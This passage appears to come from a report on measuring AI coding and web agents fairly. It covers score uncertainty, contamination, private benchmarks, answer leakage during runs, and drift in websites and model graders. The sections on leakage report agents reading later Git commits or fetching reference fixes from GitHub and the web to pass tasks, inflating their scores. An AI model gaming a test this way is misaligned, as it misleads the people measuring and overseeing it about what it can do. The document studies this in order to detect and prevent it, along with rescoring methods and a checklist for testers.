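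√(0.60 × 0.40/50) ≈ 0.069

or about 7 points. The 95% interval runs from about 46% to 74%.

Repeated runs on the same tasks don't show how much a score depends on the choice of tasks. In SWE-rebench's February window, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 65.3% with a reported standard error of 0.66 points, which measures only how much the score varied between runs on the same 57 tasks. The model solved 34 tasks in all five runs and 17 in none, so the result depended mostly on which tasks were in the window. If the tasks are treated as a random sample of similar repairs, the standard error is about 6 points, compared with a gap of 7.3 points between the models ranked first and twentieth.

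Comparing two models on the same tasks is more precise, for the same reason as with a control model. Suppose that on 50 tasks model A solves six that B fails, and B solves four that A fails. A leads by 4 points, and the standard error of the lead is

√((10/50 − 0.04²)/50) ≈ 0.063

or about 6 points. It would have been nearly 10 if each model had received its own 50 tasks. Even so, a lead of 4 points means little. To distinguish a 5-point lead from zero, the tester needs a standard error of about 2.5 points. If the models still disagree on a fifth of the tasks, that takes about 320 tasks, or more than six months of a benchmark that adds 50 a month.

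Scores from different windows are even harder to compare. AI-Radar reports a score of 51.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 on the 48 tasks from January 2026, 13.6 points below its February score. The same model was tested on different tasks with a changed harness, and the standard error of the difference is about 9 points, so the rise could also be due to chance.

### Faulty tasks and familiar projects

Automatic filters let faulty tasks through, even when they are much stricter than SWE-rebench's. To build *Longtail-SWE*, a benchmark of tasks in 13 less common programming languages, Dobrovolskii, Badertdinov and Golubev (2026) had agents attempt every candidate task. Other models then used those attempts to find and repair faults in the description or the tests. Three judge models had to accept each task before it could enter the pool of 237. The researchers later examined 5,688 stored attempts with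 the help of newer models and removed 35 tasks (15%) that they could not repair without changing what the task was about. Some tests had rejected valid solutions or left part of the requested work unchecked.

If 15% of tasks reject every correct solution, a perfect programmer scores 85%. Such faults lower the scores of models that solve the tasks themselves more than the scores of models that have memorized the original fixes.

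New issues can also come from projects that models already know. *swe-rebench-leaderboard* (Andriushchenko, 2026) is a public release of 860 past leaderboard tasks that anyone can run. Of the 100 that the listing displays, eight come from SymPy, Astropy and xarray, which are also in SWE-bench, and another ten come from the SQL translator sqlglot. A model that knows SymPy's code well has an advantage on a new SymPy issue that it would not have on a company's private code. A tester also learns less from ten tasks in one project than from ten in different projects, since a model that understands sqlglot may do well on all of its tasks.

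Finally, new tasks become training data. Nebius publishes its past leaderboard tasks with working environments, and it released the 32,079 tasks of the larger collection so that developers could train agents on them with reinforcement learning. A window that is safe for this month's models can therefore be unsafe for next year's. Some results are already in doubt when they are published. SWE-rebench marks a result as possibly contaminated if any task is older than the model's release, which applies to the score of GPT-5.4, dated 5 March 2026, on the February tasks.

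### SWE-Bench Pro

Keeping tasks private avoids the race against the calendar. SWE-Bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI released in September 2025, combines public and private tasks:

| Part | Tasks | Source | Who can see the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source projects | Everyone |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 other open-source projects | Scale AI |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 private codebases from startups | Scale AI |

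According to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks are in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript. The benchmark's makers also added explicit requirements and the names that the tests use, to keep correct solutions from failing.

Scale AI keeps the held-out tasks private to check later whether models have overfitted to the public ones. A model that improves on the public part but not on the held-out part has probably learned something specific to the public tasks. A gap between the two scores at one point in time is weaker evidence, because the two sets draw on different projects and one may be harder. Only the commercial part uses code that was never public. The repairs behind the held-out tasks are still on GitHub, so a model may have been trained on them, though not as benchmark tasks.

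For the open-source parts, Scale AI chose projects with copyleft licences such as the GPL. Anyone who distributes software that includes copyleft code must release that software under the same terms. Scale AI hopes that model developers will leave such code out of their training data to avoid legal trouble. Some do filter by licence, as with The Stack, a dataset that accepted only code with permissive licences. But a licence has no effect on developers who ignore it or believe that training on the code is lawful.

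The licences did not keep the benchmark free of contamination. OpenAI's recall tests found some, though it was milder than on SWE-bench Verified. Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI's launch notes for GPT-5.5 attached a warning to the model's score on the public part that "labs have noted evidence of memorization". The best score on that part rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It is unknown how much of the rise came from exposure.

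### Company code and newly written tasks

Some 2026 benchmarks use only private material. Specific Labs licensed production code from businesses for the benchmark in *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026). One task is to fix a billing service that issues invoices without tax. The agent has to work out how each business on the platform handles tax, consult a simulated tax authority and file completed sales under the right invoice numbers. Neither the code nor the solution is on the public internet.

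Real-SWE has ten tasks. Specific Labs ran each of eight model and harness combinations eight times on each task, for 640 scored runs. Claude Fable 5.1 led with 38.8%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 33.8%. The benchmark is smaller than the 640 runs suggest, because each combination's 80 runs cover only ten different tasks. A score of 38.8% has a standard error of about 5 points if every task is equally hard for the model, and about 15 if the model always solves some tasks and never solves the rest.

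Testers can also write new tasks for public code. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026), practising engineers wrote 100 change requests for 87 open-source projects, along with reference solutions that are kept private. A model may have been trained on the projects, but no one had published the solutions. Each grader had to give the reference solution full marks and the unchanged code zero. Nearly half of the tasks also came with deliberately lazy or deceptive solutions that the grader had to classify correctly.

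GPT-6 Astra scored 63.7% on these tasks and Fable 5.1 scored 46.5%, the reverse of their order on Real-SWE. Pigott used a single harness, while Specific Labs ran each model in its developer's own product or another company's. The benchmarks also tested different work, and Fable 5.1's small lead on Real-SWE could be chance. Exposure to published answers is an unlikely explanation, so two uncontaminated benchmarks can still rank the same models differently.

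### Secrecy and outside checking

AI developers also report scores on benchmarks that nobody else can see. Ganhotra describes three examples from 2026. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on Expert-SWE, an internal benchmark, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4. It reported no scores for other companies' models and did not say what the benchmark contains or how it was vetted. Anthropic reported results for Claude Opus 4.7 on an internal coding evaluation and compared them only with those of its own previous model. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, featured results on its own benchmark, CursorBench.

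Secret internal benchmarks are useful because their tasks can resemble the developer's real work and competitors can't train on them. The developer can also keep the tasks out of its own training data, since it knows exactly what they are. But the results can still be misleading. If a company repeatedly picks whichever version of a model does best on its internal test, it will favour versions that suit that test, even if no model trained on any of the tasks.

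A more basic problem is that outsiders can't tell whether private tasks are any good. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro in February 2026 as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified, but withdrew the recommendation in July after an audit reported in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. OpenAI could run this audit because it had access to the tasks in the benchmark's public part. Nobody outside OpenAI can audit Expert-SWE in the same way, and internal benchmarks probably have some of the same faults.

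Ganhotra therefore argues for "no leaderboard without an audit trail", and would hold internal benchmarks to the same rule. The trail would include the results of a manual review, the requirements hidden in the tests and the checks for leakage. A benchmark's owner can provide most of this without revealing the tasks. An outside reviewer can inspect the tasks under a confidentiality agreement, and the owner can publish old tasks after replacing them.

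Another compromise is to release a sample of the tasks. Pigott published 24 of the 100 tasks with their graders and held back the other 76. Readers can judge the quality of the 24, but these represent the rest fairly only if they were chosen at random or close to it. The split may also help detect contamination later. If a future model improves much more on the public tasks than on the private ones, exposure is a likely reason, though with only 24 public tasks the difference would have to be large to rule out chance.

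An internal benchmark is reasonable evidence that a developer's new model beats its old one, provided the setup stayed the same, but it is poor evidence that the new model beats a competitor's.

### How private tasks leak

To test a model that runs on its developer's servers, the tester has to send it the tasks. The developer receives the issue, every file the agent opens and the output of every command. The gold patch and hidden tests can stay on the tester's machines, but when the model succeeds, the developer's logs also contain the model's working solution.

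Whether those logs can enter training data depends on the contract, the account settings and how carefully the company follows them. The tester can't verify any of this from outside. Repeated testing increases the exposure. Real-SWE ran each task 64 times, across models from seven companies.

A tester can ask model companies for terms that forbid training on the tasks and limit their storage, and can run models with downloadable weights on private machines. Recording when each task was first sent to each company also helps, because any later model from that company may have been trained on the task unless the contract forbids it. A benchmark that has to last for years should therefore keep some tasks unused.

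Tasks can also leak in more ordinary ways, such as when an engineer posts a solution or a researcher publishes the full record of an agent's work, which contains the task. Specific Labs published the complete instructions for the invoice task, but not the code or the solution, to show readers what Real-SWE is like.

### Canary strings and passwords

Some benchmark makers want their tasks to be downloadable but kept out of training data. One method is a canary string, a long random code that they put in every file, usually with a request not to train on the benchmark. A developer can search its training data for the code and delete any document that contains it.

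The string also works as a test, because a model that can complete the code from its first half has almost certainly trained on text that included it. The chance of guessing the rest is practically zero. But that text may have been an article about the benchmark rather than the tasks themselves. And as with other recall tests, a model that can't complete the string may still have trained on the files.

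A canary works only if developers search for it and every copy of the task still contains it. Someone who pastes one problem into a forum will probably leave the string out. A canary also doesn't protect the original source of a mined task. The fix to Django's username check was on GitHub before SWE-bench existed, and that page has no canary. Canaries therefore suit tasks written for a benchmark, such as Pigott's, much better than tasks collected from public repositories.

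Makers can also put the files in an encrypted archive and publish the password next to it. Programs that collect web pages for training normally don't enter passwords, so they get only unreadable data. But people can still open the archive, and if one of them uploads the contents elsewhere without a password, those programs can collect that copy. An agent with internet access may also be able to open the archive.

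Both methods prevent accidental contamination, but they don't stop a developer who wants the tasks. They take almost no effort, so a benchmark maker has little reason to leave them out.

### Choosing between new and private tasks

New public tasks run in one fixed harness are usually best for comparing models from different companies, because anyone can inspect the tasks and no company has had special access to them. The tester should use only tasks from after the latest safe date among the models, and combine windows until there are enough tasks. Three months at 50 tasks a month gives 150. If two models get different results on a fifth of them, the standard error of the difference between their scores is between 3 and 4 points, so a 10-point lead is meaningful but a 3-point lead could easily be chance.

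New tasks are less suitable for tracking progress over a year or more, because each window has a different difficulty. A fixed private set is better, as long as the harness is also fixed and the owner keeps some tasks in reserve. A tester who has only a live benchmark can run one or two older models on every new window and track how far ahead newer models are. Public leaderboards don't always allow this. For example, SWE-rebench regularly retires older models, and the GPT-5 versions it dropped in January 2026 have no scores for February's tasks.

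A company choosing a coding tool should build a small private test from its own recent bug fixes. Running the test shows the tasks to the tool's vendor, but the vendor will see the company's code anyway once the company starts using the tool, so this leak matters less than it would for a published benchmark, provided the contract covers the trial. The company should test the whole product, not just the model inside it. In SWE-rebench's February results, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 65.3% of tasks in the standard harness at $1.12 per task, while Anthropic's own product, Claude Code, solved 58.4% with the same main model at $4.91 per task. Part of the reason may be that such products sometimes stop to ask a question, which nobody answers in an automated test. Programmers at the company would answer, so the trial should include them as well as automatic scores.

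## Preventing answers from reaching the agent during the test

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, pointed out in 2025 that run-time leakage can compromise even a task that appeared after the model's release. Benchmark makers who collect tasks from GitHub need the original fix to build and check each task, so the fix is normally public before any agent starts work. Testers can control what the agent reaches during the test, even though they can't erase what the model memorized in training.

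### The version history in SWE-bench

Git records a project's history as a series of saved changes, called commits. Each SWE-bench task runs in a container, which packages the project with the software it needs. The container held the project's files as they stood before the fix, but the Git history could still contain later commits, including the fix. An agent could read these commits without internet access.

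*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) traces the discovery to *Repo state loopholes during agentic evaluation*, a 2025 report on SWE-bench's GitHub page. SWE-bench's maintainers said they had tried to hide the later commits, but their code had a bug. They said the leak affected a tiny fraction of agents in a tiny fraction of runs, but they gave no count, had made only a quick search and had no automatic way to check old runs.

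Two later checks fit their account. CAISI searched its own records of runs on 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks and found that Claude Opus 4 had sometimes viewed later commits, but never the one that fixed the issue it was working on. SWE-bench (2025) compared leaderboard submissions with the gold patches. After excluding one apparent upload error, it found that an average of 6.7% of the answers to SWE-bench Verified contained the exact gold patch, and that no submission exceeded 13%. This makes large-scale word-for-word copying unlikely, but an agent can also reword a fix it has read.

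The maintainers changed the containers to remove later commits and made a follow-up change in early 2026, according to Jain's Cursor study, *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*. These changes did not reach every copy or every related benchmark. Jain's team was still using containers from before the first change. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) reports that the clean-up code for SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages, worked only on Python projects. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) reports that SWE-Bench Pro's containers also kept the code fixes. The table shows how far scores fell when researchers removed the later commits.

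| Benchmark | Model | Fall in score |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.0 points |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Kimi 2.6 | 5.0 points |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Qwen 3.6-flash | 2.0 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.9 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.7 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | GPT-5.4 | 3.3 points |

The Multilingual results come from single runs on 300 tasks, so a 2-point drop is only six tasks. But none of the eight models in that experiment scored higher after the clean-up, which would be unlikely if the later commits had made no difference.

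The SWE-Bench Pro figures come from *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026). Opus 4.6 opened the commit with the fix in only 4.67% of tasks. Its score fell by more than that, so the rest of the drop must come from other ways of viewing the history or from chance. Jain blocked both the history and most of the internet on the same benchmark, and Opus 4.6's score fell by less than 1 point. The two teams used different harnesses, and Jain notes that prompts affect how often agents look for answers. Testers therefore can't correct their own scores with a figure from someone else's study.

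### Fixes on the open web

Agents can also find a public fix on GitHub, in copies of the project and in newer releases of the software. In CAISI's 2025 records, OpenAI's o3 solved 2 of 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks after reading a newer version of the code. Jain found far more copying in 2026, using a model to review 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro without showing it which had passed. The reviewing model classified 63% of the successful runs as having retrieved the fix, mostly from the web. When Jain sealed the environment, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

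Dan and colleagues at Scale AI and Reflection AI found a similar effect while revising SWE-Bench Pro. One leading model copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of those 351. The other 114 make up about 16% of the benchmark's 731 tasks, close to the 14 points that Opus 4.8 lost in Jain's test. As with recall from training, copying inflated the score by much less than the share of tasks it affected, because the model could solve most of those tasks by itself.

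Newer models don't always copy more. Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in only 32 of 642 runs on the revised benchmark with the network open.

### Three levels of leakage in search agents

Blocking the internet isn't an option when the test measures how well an agent searches it. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) named the problem of agents finding test answers while they search in *Search-Time Data Contamination*. They looked for visits to Hugging Face, which hosts many benchmark datasets. They report that on three question-answering benchmarks, agents found the dataset with its answers for about 3% of questions. Accuracy on those questions fell after the researchers blocked the site.

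Checking for one site misses answers on forums and exam-preparation pages, and a visit to a dataset page doesn't prove that the agent saw an answer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, therefore distinguish three levels:

1. Benchmark metadata leakage: the search results include addresses that name the benchmark or point to sites likely to host its questions. The agent has not yet opened a page.
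2. Question-context leakage: a page contains the wording of the question, or the source it came from, but not the answer.
3. Explicit answer leakage: a page contains both the question and the correct answer.

They detected the first level by matching addresses against a list of patterns. For the second, they measured the longest stretch of text shared by the question and the page, as a share of the question's length. For the third, they had DeepSeek V4 Pro judge whether the page paired the exact question with its answer. People checked the answer leaks this method flagged on the MedQA benchmark and found that about 95% were real. On a sample from the Medbullets benchmark, all the flagged leaks were real, but the method missed one in six of the real leaks.

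The main experiment tested Tongyi Deep Research, an agent with public weights, on 6,803 questions from six medical and scientific benchmarks. HLE-149 is a set of biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's counts, and one question can appear in several columns.

| Benchmark | Metadata | Question context | Explicit answer | Score where the answer leaked | Overall score |
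|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 74.5% | 14.3% | 24.3% | 94.9% | 87.3% |
| MMLU (medical) | 29.8% | 2.9% | 7.7% | 97.6% | 94.9% |
| Medbullets | 31.9% | 4.0% | 3.0% | 88.9% | 76.2% |
| MedQA | 31.5% | 2.1% | 2.7% | 97.1% | 91.3% |
| HLE-149 | 48.3% | 3.4% | 2.0% | 100% | 24.8% |
| MedXpertQA | 40.6% | Under 0.1% | 0.9% | 73.9% | 40.6% |

Agents clearly benefited only when they found explicit answers. They scored higher on questions with metadata leakage than on the others in four benchmarks and lower in two. The address patterns covered all of GitHub and any address containing the word "test", so many matches were probably harmless. Finding the question without its answer didn't consistently help either.

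Wang and colleagues estimate that leakage inflated the agent's score on HLE-149 by up to 4%. This matches the gap between its overall score of 24.8% and its score of 20.8% on questions with no detected leakage. But the method found explicit answers for only 3 of the 149 questions, which could have added at most 2 points. The rest of the gap could come from chance or from differences in question difficulty.

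On MedMCQA, the agent scored about 84.7% on the questions without explicit answers. The inflation formula, applied to explicit answers alone, gives an estimate of 0.243 × (94.9 − 84.7), or about 2.5 points. The true figure is larger if the leaked questions were harder than the rest.

Some commercial agents found answers much more often. On the first 100 MedQA questions, Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60. It scored 97% without search and 99% with it, so these leaks could have raised its score only slightly. Valyu Deep Research, which searches a more selective collection of sources, had no leaks on those questions. On 100 questions from PubMedQA, a benchmark built from medical abstracts that Valyu can search, it had leaks on 65 according to the paper's appendix, though the main text gives 78%.

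### What each remedy loses

| Remedy | What the test loses | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|
| No internet | Online documentation and pages linked from the issue | Answers inside the container |
| Blocked domains | Useful pages on the blocked sites | Copies on other sites |
| Frozen copy of the web | Newer pages and the difficulties of live search | Answers included in the copy |
| Later commits removed | Nothing a programmer would have had at the time | Similar fixes in earlier commits |
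| All history removed | Evidence of when and why the code changed | Answers in other files or online |
| Transcript review | No tools or information | Anything the reviewer misses |

In tests of software repair, it is usually better to cut off the agent's internet access, even though the agent loses some information. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) does this, while acknowledging that some issues link to pages or images that the agent then can't see. Testers can reduce this loss by saving those pages in the container after checking that they don't contain the fix.

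Blocking individual sites preserves more of the web, but no blocklist is complete. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* reports that even blocking GitHub was harder than the AI company had expected. Dan and colleagues instead allow connections only to the model while the agent works. Jain's harness also allows connections to package registries, so agents can install software. This is more realistic but riskier, because a newer release of the library the agent is working on may contain the fix. The tester can avoid that risk by preinstalling everything the task needs.

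A frozen copy of the web is the best choice for comparing search agents because every agent searches the same pages in every run. Testing on a copy doesn't measure how well an agent handles the live web, though. Valyu's results on PubMedQA show that a limited collection can still contain many of the answers if the benchmark came from it, so the tester has to search the copy for the benchmark's questions before using it.

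How much Git history to remove is more debatable. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes an agent that found the needed change in the project's history and followed it almost line by line. The study notes that a human developer would have looked there too, and that even an older commit may contain the answer. Its default harness leaves only one commit, as does Jain's. *Claw-SWE-Bench* removes only the history after the starting point. Removing only this later history is enough for a test of realistic repair work, where earlier fixes are legitimate evidence. Leaving a single commit is better for testing whether the model can work out the repair itself.

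Reviewing transcripts (the records of what the agent did) finds leaks that the tester didn't anticipate. However, many commercial search agents show only the pages they visited and a summary. A crude review can also fail agents for normal work. For example, *Yet Even Less Is Even Better* marks a successful run as failed if the agent used certain commands for viewing history, even if they didn't reveal the fix.

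### Rescoring compromised runs

If a review finds compromised runs, the tester can count them as failures, drop them or rerun them without the leak. This choice can greatly affect the score. In Jain's audit, 637 of the 731 runs (87.1%) passed, but the agent had retrieved the fix in about 401 of those (63%), leaving about 236 clean passes.

Anthropic rescored a much milder case, Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, which tests finding obscure information on the web and has 1,266 tasks, according to The Decoder. Anthropic found 11 compromised solutions in the multi-agent run. After it removed the leaks and reran those tasks, 8 answers were still correct.

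| Treatment of compromised passes | Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro | Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp |
|---|---|---|
| Left as they were | 637/731 = 87.1% | 1,099/1,266 = 86.81% |
| Counted as failures | 236/731 = 32.3% | 1,088/1,266 = 85.94% |
| Dropped | 236/330 = 71.5% | 1,088/1,255 = 86.69% |
| Rerun | 73.0% (all tasks rerun) | 1,096/1,266 = 86.57% |

Counting compromised passes as failures produces a score that is useful only as a lower limit, because it assumes that the model could not have solved any of those tasks itself. For Opus 4.8, this method gives 32.3%, less than half its score in the sealed environment.

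Dropping compromised passes looks accurate here, but partly by luck. The 71.5% score still counts compromised failures. The audit found web lookups in 57% of all runs and history searches in 9%, so between 417 and 482 runs were compromised, depending on how many runs involved both. Dropping all of them would give a score between 75% and 95%. The remaining tasks may also be easier, if the agent looked for answers mainly when it was stuck.

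It is best to rerun the tasks, all of them if possible, because this measures what the model can do without the leak. If the tester reruns only the compromised passes, some may fail by chance, but no earlier failure can become a pass, so the score will tend to be slightly too low. When only a few runs are compromised, the choice of method hardly affects the score. In a single-agent BrowseComp run, Anthropic marked three solutions wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%.

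### A checklist for testers

1. Decide whether web search and project history are part of the skill being tested.
2. Check every container for later commits, including containers for other programming languages and old local copies. Remove the commits before the agent starts.
3. Search the other files for answers. CAISI once found that it had left a solution in a configuration file.
4. Install the required software first, then close the network except for the connection to the model. Turn off any web tools that the model's developer runs on its own servers.
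5. For a search test, look for the questions in the frozen copy and remove pages that give their answers.
6. Apply the agent's patch to a fresh container and grade it there, so that other changes the agent made to its container can't affect the result.
7. Confirm that the gold patch passes every task in the sealed environment and that an empty patch fails every task.
8. Save complete transcripts. Have a model flag suspicious runs, and have people check the flagged runs and a random sample of the others.
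9. Choose the rescoring rule before seeing any scores, and apply it to every model.

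## Keeping tasks valid when websites, software and graders change

Tasks can stop working even if the test environment is sealed to keep answers out. On a live website, a task can become easier and then impossible without anyone editing it. WebVoyager, a 2024 benchmark of 643 tasks on 15 live websites, includes a task to find a hotel in Bali from 1 to 4 January 2024. In September 2023, an agent would have had to click through several months of the booking site's calendar to reach those dates. By late December it would have needed one click, and a few days later the site no longer offered the dates.

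A task can also still be possible after its answer key goes out of date. Software updates cause the same kinds of drift, as do new versions of the models that grade answers or, in some benchmarks, play the user.

### Expired dates and blocked websites

For *Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026), two people audited every WebVoyager task. More than 75 tasks had fixed dates, many of which had passed. Evaluators usually moved the dates forward. One team added eight months, and many others gave no details. The size of the shift matters because a more distant date takes more clicks to reach. Other tasks depend on the time of day or the visitor's location. A search for locksmiths "open now" has different answers at noon and midnight, and ESPN's homepage shows or hides some sports depending on where the visitor is.

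Evaluators also dropped tasks they considered impossible, and each team dropped a different number. The last column below is calculated from the others.

| Agent | Tasks scored | Reported score | Score if every dropped task counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser Use | 588 | 89% | 81% |
| Skyvern 2.0 | 635 | 85.8% | 84.7% |
| Convergence | 640 | 82% | 81.6% |

Browser Use's lead disappears in the last column. That column understates scores if the dropped tasks were impossible, but Akkil and colleagues found that many of the 55 tasks Browser Use dropped were difficult but possible. Skyvern's score has a different problem, because the company made some tasks easier, such as by changing a request for a five-star cookie recipe to one with at least 4.5 stars.

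Mind2Web, a benchmark from 2023, had aged even more. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, checked 650 randomly chosen tasks and found that 47% were invalid or had an outdated recorded solution. An agent may still be able to complete a task whose recorded solution is outdated by taking another route. The researchers then built Online-Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on 136 live websites. They kept 167 of the original tasks, rewrote 24, took 34 from an earlier update and wrote 75 new ones. They promised that if a task stops working, they will replace it with one of similar difficulty.

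In *Back to Basics* (2026), researchers removed 107 WebVoyager tasks: 48 that earlier evaluators had treated as impossible, 43 on the Cambridge Dictionary site, which blocked their browser, and 16 with outdated wording. They moved the dates in another 64 tasks forward by three years. One agent scored 60.3% on all 643 tasks and 69.2% on the remaining 536, so removing tasks alone raised its score by nearly nine points. On Online-Mind2Web, the researchers removed 20 tasks on nine websites that blocked them, and the same agent's score rose only from 25.7% to 26.1%.

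Which websites block an agent depends partly on how the tests are run. The researchers found that bot checks became more frequent as they sent more requests from one IP address, so they waited two minutes between Online-Mind2Web tasks on the same site. A team that runs its tests faster, or from another network, may see different tasks fail.

Outdated answer keys are harder to notice than blocked pages. In *WebFovea* (2026), the reference answers to 13 of 100 live-site tasks no longer matched the site or used a different definition of the requested quantity. Another 16 tasks were on sites the researchers couldn't reach. They suggest saving a timestamped screenshot with each reference answer. A reviewer could then tell whether the answer had gone out of date or been wrong from the start.

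### The repair of OSWorld

OSWorld gives an agent a virtual Linux computer with an internet connection. Its makers spent more than 400 hours checking the tasks before releasing it in April 2024. Even so, they had collected about 300 reports of problems by July 2025, according to XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025). About ten people spent roughly two months on the repairs.

Many of the problems came from outside the benchmark. Speedtest.net had removed the export button that one task needed. The car rental site Budget.com had added a CAPTCHA, a puzzle to block automated visitors. Chrome had changed the addresses of its settings pages. Other problems depended on the speed of the tester's machine. In one task, the setup script pressed the down key eight times to place the cursor in a document. If the word processor was still loading, the cursor ended up in the wrong place and the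 agent received a different task.

XLANG Lab mostly changed the graders rather than the instructions, to keep scores as comparable as possible. Some graders now check a page's address instead of its internal structure. The team also lengthened booking windows from four months to at least eight and replaced the ticket site SeatGeek with Ticketek. It marked tasks likely to change again and published a log of the fixes. It then reran the models and listed the new scores separately.

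Epoch AI later found that OSWorld's developers had altered about another 10% of the instructions since that release. It warned that such repairs can look like progress, because models gain points on tasks that used to be impossible. About 10% of the tasks also still relied on live web data. For instance, the grader for a TripAdvisor hotel search looks for items at exact positions in the page's code, so a redesign could make the task unsolvable. By November 2026, TripAdvisor's bot detection was blocking a task even through OSWorld's proxies, and *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) left it out.

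Moving files can also cause trouble. OSWorld first stored its task files on Google Drive, which blocked all downloads when there were too many, so it moved them to Hugging Face. *Beyond Success and Failure* (2026) used the Hugging Face copy but ran only 222 of the original 369 tasks because of missing files and an unreliable network. Its scores therefore can't be compared directly with scores on the 361 tasks that most evaluators use.

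### Copies of websites break too

WebArena replaces live websites with copies that testers run themselves, including a shop, a forum, a map and Wikipedia. Its 812 tasks should therefore stay the same, but the copies need maintenance. In April 2025, the map's location search stopped returning results, and *WebChoreArena* (2025) uses the other sites but not the map. *ScaleCUA* (2025) reports that the official map container had no local database of places, so an agent could not look up a hospital's phone number. The researchers fixed this by importing map data for Pennsylvania.

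*Web$hell* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) ran only 789 of WebArena's tasks because the researchers couldn't download the Wikipedia data that the other 23 needed. Copies of websites hosted by somebody else can also disappear. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) dropped three tasks because the researchers couldn't reach the server hosting a copied shopping site.

Even on a working copy of a website, grades can be wrong if agents change the site's data. One WebArena task asks for a user's most recent order, and the answer key contains a fixed order number. If an agent places a new order during an earlier task and the tester doesn't reset the shopping site, the order number in the key will no longer be correct.

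Later releases fixed many of the graders. For *WebArena Verified*, researchers audited all 812 tasks and reduced wrongly rejected results by about 11% for the agent they tested. In ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified*, the agent now returns its answer in a fixed format while the harness records its network traffic. A program checks both, so a tester can regrade an old run without restarting the websites. Each result also includes the task's revision number and checksums for the tasks and the grader. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone edits the file.

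### Software packages and operating systems

Coding tasks can break when an installer downloads newer software. For example, if a project requires version 2 or later of a library, the installer may install version 2.1 this year and version 3.0 next year. If version 3.0 lacks a function that the project uses, even the gold patch will fail. A pinned container prevents this by storing the exact version of every package.

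Even with stored containers, Epoch AI had to leave out 16 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks, typically because the tests needed internet access or the project was incompatible with the listed packages. OpenAI scored GPT-5 on 477 of the tasks and Anthropic scored Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489, though Anthropic later repaired its setup and used all 500.

Excluding 16 tasks can change a score by at most 3.2 points, and usually changes it much less. For example, it would lower GPT-5 Mini's public score from 59.9% to 59.8%. At least one model had solved 11 of the 16 in public runs, so most of them work on some machines. But leaving broken tasks in and counting them as failures could lower a model's score by up to 3.2 points, more than the gap between many leading models.

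Pinned software also gets old. Brand and Denain noted that Python 3.9, released in 2020, would reach end of support in October 2025. Pinning keeps tasks written for such versions gradable, but the tasks are still dated.

### Models used as graders

Some benchmarks use a model to grade answers that a simple program can't check. OpenAI has since retired WebVoyager's official grader, gpt-4-vision-preview, so nobody can repeat the original grading exactly. *Back to Basics* used GPT-4o with the same instructions instead.

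A new grader can change the score even if it is about as accurate as the old one. Suppose an agent really completes 60 of 100 tasks. The old grader accepts 90% of the successes and 10% of the failures, so it passes 54 + 4 = 58 tasks. The new one accepts 95% of the successes and 20% of the failures, so it passes 57 + 8 = 65. The old grader is right on 90 tasks and the new one on 89, but the score rises by seven percentage points. For an agent that really completes 90 tasks, switching graders adds only 5.5 points on average. A tester therefore can't correct every score by subtracting the same number.

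Newer graders are not reliably better. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) compared Qwen3 models of increasing size and successive MiniMax releases as graders on four datasets. Only the step from the 1.7-billion- to the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gave a robust improvement.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) recommends testing a new grader on a fixed set of answers from the same kind of task before using it. If the new grader no longer distinguishes good answers from bad ones, the tester should not use it. If it ranks the answers differently, the tester has to regrade the old results. If it only scores everything higher or lower, adjusting the scores is enough.

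Rescoring the same fixed answers can reveal unannounced changes to a grader. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), each grader scored the same 12 essays at three points during data collection. The results did not support the hypothesis that the graders had silently changed, but one provider withdrew its model partway through the study. Small differences between checks may also be due to chance. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports that a grader's verdicts can flip between runs even when its version and settings stay the same, so testers need repeated runs to know how much variation is normal.

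The grader's instructions need a version number too. *Who Drifted* (2026) simulated an unannounced change in scoring policy by keeping the same grader model and telling it to be stricter.

### Models used as simulated users

In τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations, a model plays the customer, and changing that model can affect the agent's score as much as changing the grader. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on a set of retail tasks and changed only the customer. The agent's success rate differed by nearly nine points depending on whether Claude Sonnet 3.7 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the customer. In *UserProxyBench* (2026), one GPT-5.5 agent's average score ranged from 0.644 to 0.796 depending on the simulated user.

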